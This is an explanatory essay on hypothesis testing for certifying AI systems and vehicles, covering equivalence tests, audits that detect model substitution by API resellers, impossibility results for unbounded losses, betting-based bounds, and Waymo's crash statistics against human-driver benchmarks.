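A customer can rule out any test that is less likely to raise the alarm after some change than after no change. The tests that remain are called unbiased. In the example, this rules out the one-sided tests and the uneven split in the last row. Of the remaining tests, the even split is the most powerful against every shift. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, uses the power of the even split as the benchmark for problems with two directions. A customer who would be delighted by an improvement has no reason to insist on an alarm for one, and so no reason to require an unbiased test.

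Requiring symmetry leads to the same test. An invariant test gives the same result whether the average rises 5 points from 60 or falls 5 points, so it treats the two changes as equally important. That may be reasonable for the length of answers, but it is hard to defend for the rate of dangerous answers.

Worst-case tests maximise the lowest power over the alternative. The customer must first separate the alternative from the null by a gap, such as "a shift of at least 5 points". Rudloff and Karatzas (2010) proved in *Testing composite hypotheses via convex duality* that such a test exists if the sets of distributions satisfy compactness conditions, which roughly require them to contain their own limiting cases. Their optimal test is a likelihood-ratio test between the least favourable alternative and a least favourable mixture of null distributions. In the customer's case, that mixture is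 again the even split. A worst-case test is optimised for the change that is hardest to detect, even if that change is harmless or unlikely.

The last approach maximises average power, using weights that the customer chooses. Averaging turns the alternative into a single distribution, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies again (Song, Dulek and Gezici, 2025, *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework*). The uneven split in the table is almost exactly the best test for a customer who gives a fall four times the weight of a rise. Choosing weights puts the customer's judgement into numbers that other people can dispute. But a test with high average power may have very little power against a change with a low weight. Song and colleagues describe a compromise that maximises the average while keeping the power against every change above a set minimum.

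### Certifying that a number has stayed within a margin

As with Singh's compressed models, the absence of an alarm does not show that the model is the same, so a test that certifies sameness must use "the model has changed" as its null hypothesis. Such a test cannot certify exact sameness. To be valid, it may issue the certificate at most 5% of the time when the true average is 60.1, 60.01 or 60.001. The chance of issuing a certificate varies continuously with the true average, so that chance is also at most 5% when the average is exactly 60.

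The customer therefore needs a margin, such as 5 points. The null is then that the average has moved by at least that much, and the alternative is that it has moved by less. A uniformly most powerful test now exists, even though the alternative again includes both rises and falls. This is a standard result for one-parameter exponential families, whose theory Lehmann and Romano set out. In such a family, the likelihood ratio between any two parameter values is a constant times an exponential function of a single statistic. Examples include the bell curve with a known spread, the binomial distribution and the Poisson distribution.

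The proof extends the likelihood-ratio argument to a null with two edges, 55 and 65. For any average inside the margin, say 61, the best test certifies the outcomes for which a weighted sum of the likelihoods at the two edges, divided by the likelihood at 61, is below a threshold. This ratio is the sum of a falling exponential curve and a rising one, so it is U-shaped and the certified outcomes form an interval. Requiring the chance of a certificate to be exactly 5% at each edge determines the ends of the interval. This requirement doesn't depend on 61, so the same interval is best for every average inside the margin. The chance of a certificate is even lower further outside the margin, so the test is valid over the whole null.

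With 100 answers, the customer certifies the model if the new average lies between 58.3 and 61.7. An unchanged model passes 61% of the time. Raising this pass rate to 80% takes about 137 answers. Detecting a 5-point shift equally reliably takes 126, so for a single number, certifying closeness takes only slightly more answers than detecting a difference.

Whether a best test exists depends on which hypothesis is the null. If the null is that the average lies within the margin and the customer wants to detect that it lies outside, the best rejection regions against 50 and 70 are in opposite tails, so no test is best against both.

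Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for regulators who want to check that a certified model still behaves as it did. The test can include a tolerance for small changes. Without a tolerance, it detected the loss of some of Llama 3's safety training almost 80% of the time, even in the versions that had changed least, and false alarms stayed below 5%. With a tolerance, the null hypothesis is that behaviour has changed by no more than the tolerated amount. Rejecting this hypothesis is good evidence of a larger change, but failing to reject it does not certify that the change is small.

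Someone also has to choose the margin. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, repeatedly asked a small Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. A trivial rewording of the question moved the share of "yes" answers from 87.0% to 94.8%, in samples of 168,700 answers each. A standard test would almost certainly reject equality, although no user would care about the difference. Acharyya and colleagues therefore collect the "yes" rates for many harmless rewordings and report a change only if the new rate is far from all of them. The same data could help a customer set a margin for certification, since there is little point in making the margin smaller than the differences that harmless rewordings produce in the old model.

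### Changes in the whole distribution of answers

A model can change a great deal without changing its average score. For example, it may refuse more questions in French, or write worse code and better poems. Many tests are designed to detect any change in the distribution of answers, as customers would like, but Janssen's theorem shows that each has substantial power against only a few kinds of change.

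Think of a kind of change as a direction: some answers become more common and others rarer, in a fixed pattern. Two directions are orthogonal if their patterns are uncorrelated over the old model's answers. For a test of level α, let the excess power in a direction be the largest gap between its power and α, for shifts of up to *K* standard errors in that direction. Janssen proved that, over any collection of orthogonal directions,

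sum of (excess power)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

For a level of 5% and shifts of 2.5 standard errors, as in the customer's example, the right-hand side is about 24.6, however many directions are considered. Each direction in which a test has 70% power adds 0.65², or about 0.42, to the left-hand side, so no test can have that much power in more than 58 orthogonal directions. A test that spreads its power evenly has at most 21% power in each of 1,000 directions, or 10% in each of 10,000, compared with 71% for a test built for a single direction.

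The proof treats the test's decision as a random variable that equals 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. If nothing has changed, its variance is α(1 − α). The excess power against a particular shift is the covariance between the decision and that shift's likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratios for orthogonal directions are independent, and each has a variance of at most e^(K²) − 1. A variable's squared correlations with a set of independent variables add up to at most 1, so the decision can't correlate strongly with many of the likelihood ratios. Writing this bound in terms of covariances gives the inequality.

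Janssen proved the theorem for an idealised model with bell-shaped noise, then constructed ordinary distributions on the real line for which the theorem holds at every sample size. Collecting more answers helps because a given change then equals more standard errors, so an all-purpose test may eventually detect it. But at any sample size there are many changes that a specialised test would probably catch and the all-purpose test would probably miss.

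Janssen advises finding out which directions a test favours before using it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to shifts in the median. In 1937 Neyman proposed tests that concentrate on a few directions chosen in advance. A tester could instead maximise the worst-case power over *d* directions, but Janssen (2003) showed in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* that the shift needed to reach a given power then grows like d^(1/4). Testing a hundred times as many directions therefore requires about ten times as many answers.

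### Audits of commercial services

Every audit of a language model has to choose, explicitly or not, which kinds of difference to look for. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) do this by choosing a measure of similarity between texts. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more alike two answers from the same source are than two answers from different sources. To see how large this value would be by chance, the customer can shuffle the labels "service" and "trusted copy" many times and recalculate it. If both sources run the same model, the labels are arbitrary, so the true labels produce a value in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of answers, as long as the answers are independent.

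The measure of similarity affects the test's power but not its validity. Gao and colleagues got better results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word) than by treating only identical answers as similar. A test that looks for identical answers can detect any difference with enough samples, but it has little power with a small sample because long answers almost never repeat. They used 25 openings of Wikipedia articles and an average of ten continuations of each, at most 50 tokens long. The median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much lower against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

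Counting matching positions can also miss a change, because the discrepancy then depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the old model answers a question with "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, dangerous" half the time, while its replacement answers "Yes, dangerous" and "No, safe" equally often. Every word is as common in its position as before, so the true discrepancy is zero and collecting more answers doesn't help.

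In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, and some differed from the published weights as much as a different model would have.

Later audits cost less because they use questions with only a few possible answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so these frequencies help identify the model. An audit sends the service five such prompts, 50 times each, and compares the results with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint. The rule for combining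 the five comparisons gives most weight to the strongest, so one prompt can be enough to reveal a substitution. Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each for each of the others. They examined four of the impersonated models more closely, and for these the audit reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 US cents. However, its 5% significance level is only approximate because the calculation relies on large-sample formulas. A reseller who recognises the five prompts could also evade the audit by sending them to the genuine model.

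Wang and colleagues instead look at which of several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, a model chooses to use. With 20 scenarios and 50 trials of each, their audit distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. It was also much less sensitive than two other methods to system prompts, the standing instructions that providers add to customers' requests. When only the system prompt differed, it falsely reported a change in the model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 53% for the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks how the service's answers rank against those of a trusted copy.

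Wang and colleagues count these alarms as false accusations, and they are false for a customer who wants to know whether the provider has swapped the model. But the null hypothesis of Model Equality Testing is that the answers have the same distribution, and a new system prompt can make that false. A customer whose product breaks when the answers change would want the alarm. The choice of statistic therefore determines which changes matter, even if no one says so. *KBF* (2026) also treats alarms about deployment changes as false. It compares only the answers a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, because deployment changes alter these far less often.

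Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, let the auditor choose both the measure of similarity and the way of comparing the resulting distributions. The level is valid for any choice, but good power is not guaranteed. In an experiment with eight models, their procedure detected between 2% and 23% of genuine changes at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

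### Certifying that two models are close

The null hypothesis in all these audits is that the models being compared are the same, so a service passes when the data fail to reject it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to three resellers, warns that the test should not be taken to certify that a reseller serves the model it claims to. Obtaining a certificate means reversing the hypotheses, which required only a few more answers when the test concerned a single number but can be impossible when it compares whole distributions.

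Shi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, studied this problem in a general form. The trade-off function of two distributions gives, for each false-alarm rate α, the lowest possible chance of missing the difference. It is 1 − α if the distributions are identical, because no test can then beat chance, and zero if they have no answers in common. It contains more information than the total variation distance, which is at most ε exactly when the trade-off function is at least 1 − ε − α for every α. For two models at a distance of 10%, for example, any test of a single answer with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the difference at least 85% of the time.

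Shi and colleagues proved that without further assumptions no test can reliably distinguish pairs of distributions that are close from pairs that are far apart. Whatever the sample size, the two worst-case error probabilities add up to at least 1, so no test has a better worst-case guarantee than a coin toss. For example, a model might choose evenly among a trillion possible answers, and its replacement evenly among half of them, without anybody knowing which half. The total variation distance between them is 50%. Yet if a customer collects a thousand answers from each, almost certainly no answer appears twice, and the two samples look just like samples from one model. The customer therefore can't detect such a change or certify that none has occurred. The audits above succeed because the replacements happened to differ in the features measured.

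Testing becomes possible if the tester knows enough about where the differences could be. Suppose the tester doesn't know the two distributions but knows a family of sets that contains the rejection regions of all likelihood-ratio tests between them. Shi and colleagues proved that a useful test then exists if the family's Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension is finite, but not if it is infinite. This dimension is the largest number of points from which sets in the family can pick out every possible subset. If each answer has a numerical score and the likelihood ratio only rises or only falls as the score increases, the regions are half-lines. Half-lines can pick out every subset of two points, but they cannot pick out only the middle point of three, so their dimension is 2. A family with infinite dimension can pick out any half of a trillion answers, so the earlier problem returns.

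For half-lines, their theorem shows that about 3,500 answers from each model are enough to tell identical models from models more than 10% apart in total variation distance, with both error rates at most 5%. If the customer wants to tolerate differences of up to 5% and still catch those above 10%, about 14,000 answers from each model are enough.

The two error guarantees rest on different assumptions. Shi and colleagues take closeness as the null hypothesis, and their test rarely flags a model that is close to the original, whatever the distributions are. The chance of passing a model that has changed too much is bounded only if the family contains the best regions. A customer who treats a pass as a certificate is relying on this second guarantee, which depends on a modelling assumption about two unknown distributions and may not hold.

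The customer can avoid this assumption by certifying less. Suppose the customer sorts answers into 20 kinds before the audit, such as refusals, answers with code and answers in the wrong language, and each kind made up 5% of the old model's answers. The customer then collects 450 new answers and, if no kind appears more than 34 times, certifies that none has grown to 10% or more. If any kind does have a share of 10% or more, the chance that it appears 34 times or fewer is below 5%. An unchanged model passes more than four times in five. The guarantee requires only independent answers and correct sorting, but it covers only the shares of these 20 kinds. A replacement model that writes code as often as the old one, but writes it badly, will pass just as easily.

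A provider who cooperates could in principle prove much more, by using cryptographic protocols to show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without any sampling. But Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove this for one prediction by a network with 68 million parameters, which is far too slow for a commercial language model.

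## Bounding average harm when losses have no upper limit

A failure rate counts all failures equally, but some do far more harm than others. Suppose a developer sells an agent that books travel and buys supplies with its user's money. The loss on a task is the money the agent wastes, which is never negative, and the developer wants to certify that the average loss is less than 1 unit per task. A tester draws 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed collection, runs the agent on each and records the losses. The null hypothesis is that the true average loss is 1 unit or more.

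When losses have no upper limit and the tester assumes only that tasks are independent random draws, no test of whether an agent's average harm is below a given limit can do better than chance. This holds however many tasks the agent completes and however well it does on them. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*.

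### A disaster too rare to appear in the sample

A safe agent with a true average loss of 0.5 units could have an unsafe counterpart that behaves identically, except that it loses 5,001 units on one task in 10,000, at random. These disasters raise the average loss by about 0.5 units, to just over 1. The chance that 1,000 tasks include no disaster is 0.9999^1,000, or 90.5%, and in that case the counterpart's losses have exactly the same distribution as the safe agent's.

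Whatever test the tester uses, the counterpart therefore obtains a certificate at least 90.5% as often as the safe agent does. If the level is 5%, the safe agent's chance of a certificate is at most 5% divided by 0.905, or 5.5%. Rarer and larger disasters bring this ceiling down to the level itself:

| Frequency of disasters | Units lost in each | Chance of none in 1,000 tasks | Highest possible power at a 5% level |
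|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 501 | 36.8% | 13.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,001 | 90.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,001 | 99.0% | 5.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,001 | 99.9% | 5.005% |

Statisticians call this technique contamination. In general, let P be the distribution of a safe agent's losses, with an average *m* below 1. For any small ε, let the contaminated agent follow P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise lose *h* units, where *h* is just large enough to make the overall average 1:

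(1 − ε)*m* + ε*h* = 1.

The contaminated agent belongs to the null hypothesis, and a sample of *n* tasks contains no disaster with probability (1 − ε)^n. So for any test,

level ≥ (1 − ε)^n × power.

This holds for every ε above zero. As ε shrinks, (1 − ε)^n approaches 1, so the power cannot exceed the level.

The proof works for every safe agent, even one that never loses anything. After a million tasks without a loss, the tester still can't rule out a loss of 10 million units that happens once in 10 million tasks, because it would have a 90% chance of not appearing in the test. Assuming finite variance doesn't help either. Romano and Wolf (2000) point out in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that the result holds even if all the moments of the distribution are finite, as they are for every contaminated agent in the table.

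Bahadur and Savage's result also covers tests in which the tester decides after each observation whether to continue (Chen, 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*). The only requirement is that testing is certain to stop eventually, and a disaster can always be too rare to appear by then. For the same reason, an upper bound on average harm that is valid for every agent at 95% confidence must be infinite at least 95% of the time.

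When losses have no upper limit, a tester can still show that an agent is unsafe, though not that it is safe. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a one in *k* chance of reaching *k* times its average. If the true average loss were 1 unit or less, the observed average would have at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 units, so an observed average of 20 is good evidence that the agent loses more than 1 unit per task on average.

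### Why the t-test fails

Most testers would use a t-test here, estimating the standard error from the spread of the observed losses and certifying the agent if their average was at least 1.645 standard errors below 1. For any agent whose losses have a finite variance, the chance of a wrongful certificate settles at 5% or less as the number of tasks grows. But the number of tasks this takes depends on the agent, and no number is enough for all agents. Romano (2004), in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems*, concluded that the level of the t-test is 100% at every sample size for most models that don't specify the shape of the distribution.

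For example, suppose an agent loses 1,001 units on one task in 100,000 and 0.99 units on every other task. Its true average loss is just over 1. In 99% of samples of 1,000 tasks, every loss is exactly 0.99, so the estimated standard error is zero and the t-test certifies the agent with apparent certainty. Making the large loss rarer and larger can bring that share of samples arbitrarily close to 100%.

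The t-test can be unreliable even when losses have a maximum. *Uniformity of the t-Test* (Canay, 2021) uses the same construction for outcomes between −1 and 1, and Romano found that the test's error rate can fail to converge to 5% even for symmetric distributions on a fixed range. Romano and Wolf show that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, has the same weakness. If all the observed losses are zero, every resampled loss is also zero, and the resulting interval contains only zero.

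If a loss can't exceed 1 unit, an unseen event with a probability below one in 1,000 adds less than 0.001 units to the average, which matters only if the limit on the average is about that strict. If losses have no maximum, such an event can add any amount.

Canay describes a condition that makes the t-test valid in large samples. It caps a standardised moment slightly higher than the second, such as the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. This ratio is about 1.6 for a bell curve and about 316 for the agent that loses 0.99 units on almost every task. If the ratio stays below a fixed ceiling for all the agents under consideration, the t-test's level approaches 5% for all of them together. But the tester has to assume this ceiling holds and can't check it from the sample, because the disasters that would raise the ratio are the ones missing from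 the sample.

### The general condition for a nontrivial test

Bahadur and Savage's theorem is about averages, but a more general condition covers any pair of hypotheses. Charles Kraft published the original version in 1955 and credited it to Lucien Le Cam. Suppose we choose an unsafe system at random, with any probabilities we like, and collect the whole sample from that system. The sample's distribution is then a mixture of the null hypothesis. Choosing among safe systems in the same way gives a mixture of the alternative. By the Kraft-Le Cam theorem, under a technical condition, a nontrivial test exists exactly when the total variation distance between these two sets of mixtures is positive. The smallest achievable sum of the two worst-case error probabilities is one minus this distance.

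Separation is necessary because a test's lowest power can exceed its level by at most the total variation distance between any safe mixture and any unsafe one. The chance that a mixture is certified is an average over its members, so it is at least the lowest power for a safe mixture and at most the level for an unsafe one. These two chances can't differ by more than that distance.

Modelling testing as a game shows why separation is enough. An opponent picks one unsafe and one safe mixture, and the tester picks a test. If the tester moves second, they can use the best test for that pair, and the gap between that test's power and level equals the distance between the two mixtures. By a minimax theorem, the tester can do just as well moving first, so a single test can come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing the smallest such gap against every pair.

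For the spending agent, the distance is zero even without a lottery. Over 1,000 tasks, the safe agent and its counterpart with 5,001-unit disasters are only 9.5% apart, and the distance approaches zero as the disasters become rarer. In other problems the lottery is essential. One example is the replacement model that uses an unknown half of a trillion possible answers. Each half by itself is far from the original, but for a single answer, a lottery among all the possible halves reproduces the original exactly.

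The technical condition requires one reference distribution that gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under any of the hypotheses. Claims about averages violate it. For every amount of money on a continuous scale, some conceivable agent loses exactly that amount with positive probability, and no single distribution can give positive probability to all these amounts. Larsson and colleagues list other common cases without such a reference distribution, including the set of all symmetric distributions and the set of all distributions with a given average and a limit on their variance.

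The theorem can give the wrong answer in such cases. One example is the chatbot that either draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 or repeats a stored one. Any random choice from a finite list of stored numbers is at distance 1 from the uniform draw, because the uniform draw has probability 0 of landing on the list. The theorem would therefore wrongly imply that one output is enough for a perfect test.

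Larsson and colleagues found the condition that works for all hypotheses. It uses the distance between the closures of the sets of mixtures, where a set's closure is the set plus all its limits. A distribution is a limit if, for any finite list of events, some mixture in the set matches its probabilities as closely as one likes. The even draw is a limit of lotteries over stored numbers, because for any division of the numbers between 0 and 1 into finitely many bins, a lottery with one stored number per bin can give every bin the same probability as the even draw. The distance between the closures is therefore zero.

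The paper also proves a version that needs no limits. A nontrivial test exists exactly when the tester can sort the possible samples into finitely many bins so that the bin probabilities of every unsafe mixture differ from those of every safe mixture by at least some fixed positive distance.

The definition of a limit affects whether a test appears to exist. Suppose one kind of chatbot stores a number below 0.5 and another stores a number above 0.5. One output is enough to tell them apart. But under weak convergence, the most familiar notion of a limit, stored numbers that approach 0.5 from below have the same limit as those that approach it from above, which would wrongly suggest that no test exists. Larsson and colleagues' definition separates the two kinds because the tester can put the boundary between two bins at 0.5.

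Some of the limits are not probability distributions in the usual sense. For example, if the first agent in a sequence always loses 1 unit, the second always loses 2, and so on, a limit of the sequence gives probability zero to each whole number of units but probability one to the whole numbers together. Ordinary probability rules this out because the probabilities of separate outcomes on a list must add up to the probability of the whole list, even when the list is infinite. Finitely additive probability requires this only for finite lists. No real agent has losses distributed this way, but the proof needs such limits because a sequence of mixtures can move towards ever larger losses, and the minimax theorem applies only if the sequence has a limit within the set.

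### What a maximum loss makes possible

Larsson and colleagues' example of bounded averages shows why certification becomes possible again when losses have a known maximum. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, unsafe agents have an average loss of at least *b*, and safe agents have an average loss of at most *a*, where *a* < *b*. The tester runs one task, observes a loss of *x* and issues a certificate with probability 1 − *x*. An unsafe agent obtains it with probability at most 1 − *b* and a safe one with probability at least 1 − *a*, so the test's lowest power exceeds its level by *b* − *a*. No test on one task can do better, because if two agents always lose either 0 or 1, and one loses 1 with probability *b* and the other with probability *a*, their chances of certification can differ by at most *b* − *a*.

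With a maximum of 10 units, a limit of 1 unit and safe agents that average 0.5 units or less, this advantage is 5 percentage points per task. With a maximum of 10,000 units it is only 0.005 percentage points, and it approaches zero as the maximum grows.

A tester can extend the idea to many tasks by randomly converting each loss into a pass or a failure. If the maximum loss is 100 units, a loss of 30 units counts as a failure with probability 30%. The failure rate equals the average loss divided by 100, so 299 tasks without a failure certify an average loss below 1 unit, just as in the count test. The method is exact, but the randomization discards information about the sizes of the losses.

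The best-known tool that uses the sizes directly is Hoeffding's inequality of 1963. For *n* independent losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the observed average falls short of the true average by *t* or more is at most

e^(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% gives *n* = ln(20)/(2t²), or about 15,000 tasks for a margin of 0.01. If the maximum loss is 100 units, that margin is 1 unit, so even an agent with no losses would need about 15,000 tasks to show that its average loss is below 1 unit. An agent with an observed average of 0.5 units would need about 60,000.

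Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative here because, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains, using it amounts to assuming the largest possible variance, which is 1/4 on this scale. Only an agent that has the maximum loss on half its tasks and no loss on the rest has a variance that high. An agent with an average loss of 0.01 has a variance of at most 0.0099, about 25 times smaller.

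Newer methods avoid this waste by treating the test as a series of bets. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, describe the general scheme. The tester starts with one unit of play money and bets against the null hypothesis that the average loss is at least *m*. Before each task the tester chooses a stake λ, and a loss of *x* then multiplies the money by

1 + λ(*m* − *x*).

If the null hypothesis is true, these bets do not make money on average, so by Markov's inequality the tester has at most a 5% chance of ending with 20 units or more. Reaching 20 units therefore justifies a certificate at the 5% level.

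The argument requires that the tester's money never go below zero, so the largest possible loss limits the stake. If no loss can exceed 1, the tester can stake up to 1/(1 − *m*). If losses have no maximum, any positive stake could leave the tester in debt, so the tester must stake zero and the money never grows.

Suppose again that the maximum loss is 100 units and the limit is 1 unit, and that an agent loses 0.5 units on every task. With the highest permissible stake, the tester's money grows by about 0.5% per task. It reaches 20 times its starting amount, enough for a certificate, after 595 tasks, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires about 60,000. This stake is risky for the developer, because a single loss of 100 units would leave the tester with no money and make a certificate impossible. Halving the stake raises the number of tasks to 1,188, but a loss of 100 units then only halves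 the money.

Much of the research on these methods is about choosing the stakes. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives bounds for a fixed number of observations and bounds that stay valid whenever the tester stops. Voráček and Orabona fix the number of observations and recalculate the stake after each one, based on how many remain and the factor by which the money must still grow to reach its target. They stop betting once it gets there. When they applied this rule to the bets that correspond to Hoeffding's inequality, the new test rejected the null hypothesis in every case where the Hoeffding test did, and in some others.

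Romano and Wolf constructed an interval for the average of bounded data that is valid at every sample size, and its width approaches that of the usual bell-curve interval as the sample grows. They also proved that no valid interval can improve on this width in large samples. An older valid method needed almost six times as many observations to achieve the same width when the data were spread evenly over the range.

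### Whether the tester can make the maximum true

A spending cap can set an upper limit on losses. If the payment system refuses any charge that would take the total for a task above 100 units, the limit holds whatever the agent does. However, the cap has to cover everything that counts as a loss, and an agent with a capped card can still sign a long contract, cancel an insurance policy or give the card number to a fraudster. The certificate should therefore cover only charges on the card, unless other controls limit these losses too.

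The developer could also cap the user's losses by promising to refund any loss above 100 units, if it could pay. The developer would then carry the risk of disasters, and the tests would provide no more information about the size of that risk than before.

If nobody can impose a cap on losses, the developer can make a different claim. Whether a task loses more than 100 units is a yes-or-no question, so if none of 2,995 tested tasks does, the tester can certify that such losses occur on fewer than one task in 1,000. The tester can also count every loss above 100 units as exactly 100 and certify that the average of these reduced losses is below 1 unit. Both certificates assume only random sampling. But the agent that loses 5,001 units on one task in 10,000 meets both limits, with a reduced average of about 0.51 units. Neither certificate covers the part of each loss above 100 units, which accounts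 for almost half of this agent's true average.

A tester could instead assume a limit on the spread of the losses. If their standard deviation is at most 10 units, Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the variance, shows that 7,600 tasks are enough to certify an agent with an observed average of 0.5 units. But the agent with 5,001-unit disasters has a standard deviation of about 50 units. A tester who assumes a limit of 10 is therefore assuming that such disasters don't happen, when whether they happen is most of what the tester wanted to find out.

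Engineers have faced similar problems with physical systems that are expensive to test. Scovel and Steinwart (2018), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, treat a system's performance as a function of several independent inputs and assume a limit on how far each input, by itself, can move the result. The square root of the sum of these squared limits is the McDiarmid diameter, D. McDiarmid's inequality then states that the probability of a result at least *r* above its average is no more than

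e^(−2r²/D²).

The diameter can be much smaller than the full range. Suppose each task consists of ten purchases, and a cap limits each purchase to adding at most 10 units to the loss. The loss on a task can reach 100 units, but the diameter is only about 32. Certifying the average to within 1 unit then takes about 1,500 tasks, compared with 15,000 using Hoeffding's inequality with a range of 100 units.

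The design guarantees the cap on each purchase, but the assumption that the purchases are independent may be false. For example, an agent that misreads its user's request may overpay on all ten. If the ten errors always occur together, they act like a single input that can change the loss by 100 units, and the tester again needs 15,000 tasks.

Scovel and Steinwart also show how a simulation can replace most of the physical tests. They split the system's performance into the simulation's prediction and the prediction's error, and estimate the average of each separately. If the error's diameter is one hundredth of the prediction's, 10,000 simulated runs require only 100 physical tests. A developer could likewise run the agent mostly in a simulated shop and occasionally in real ones. They would need a limit on how wrong the simulation can be, and a rare disaster that happens only in real shops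 would exceed that limit.

When the diameters are unknown, Scovel and Steinwart estimate them from the range of the observed results, enlarged by a small factor. This replaces the assumed diameter with weaker assumptions, including that results near the ends of the true range are not too rare. If the largest losses occur on one task in 10,000, their formula requires about 74,000 tasks to estimate the range reliably. If such losses are rarer, the tester needs more tasks, but cannot tell how many from a sample that contains no such losses.

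## Very low failure rates in driverless cars and aircraft software

The count test is valid however strict the limit is, but showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in a hundred million trials takes about three hundred million trials without a failure. People expect limits about that strict for road deaths, and stricter ones for aircraft software. A valid test can therefore take longer than the system will be in use.

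### The mileage needed to match human drivers

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. Treating each mile as a trial, they found that 275 million miles without a death would show, at 95% confidence, that the death rate for driverless cars was no higher than the benchmark. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

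Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. A car with a death rate 20% below the human one has only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. For such a car to have an 80% chance of passing, the test would have to allow some deaths and run for 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. For a car with a death rate 5% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test would have to run for 215 billion miles.

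These larger figures rest on a bell-curve approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate for low crash numbers. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend it only when the tester expects more than 30 failures. For a car with a death rate 82% below the human one, their formula gives a required test distance of 152 million miles. That can't be right, because even a car that never kills anyone needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives the car with the 82% lower death rate a 79% chance of passing a 435-million-mile test that allows one death.

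### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost as far as the RAND calculation requires. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and reductions imply these counts:

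| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, 183 crashes give an upper confidence bound of 0.76 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 3.77, so even at that bound Waymo's cars would have a lower rate than human drivers unless the benchmark were almost five times too high.

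None of the known problems with the benchmark is that large. Waymo raised the benchmark because about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, but without this correction it would still be about 2.6. Some of the advantage may come from empty cars, which have no passengers to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts empty miles at nearly half of Waymo's total in California. But crashes in which an airbag went off, which do not depend on whether anyone was in the Waymo, also fell by 82%. An independent study of about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

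The record can't support a similar claim about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately, and explains that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At most three of the crashes in its count were fatal, though it leaves the severity of a crash open when it can't obtain the police report. The upper bound depends on how many there were:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles (95% confidence) |
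|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

A record with no deaths would still narrowly miss RAND's benchmark of 1.09. It would beat the American rate for 2022, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives as 1.34, but a record with one fatal crash would not.

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and probably also kill fewer people, but that inference assumes that deaths fall roughly in line with injuries. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark, so the human ratio of deaths to injury crashes may not apply. A software fault that killed somebody once every 100 million miles would add only about three crashes to the 183, too few to notice, but would by itself bring the death rate close to that of human drivers.

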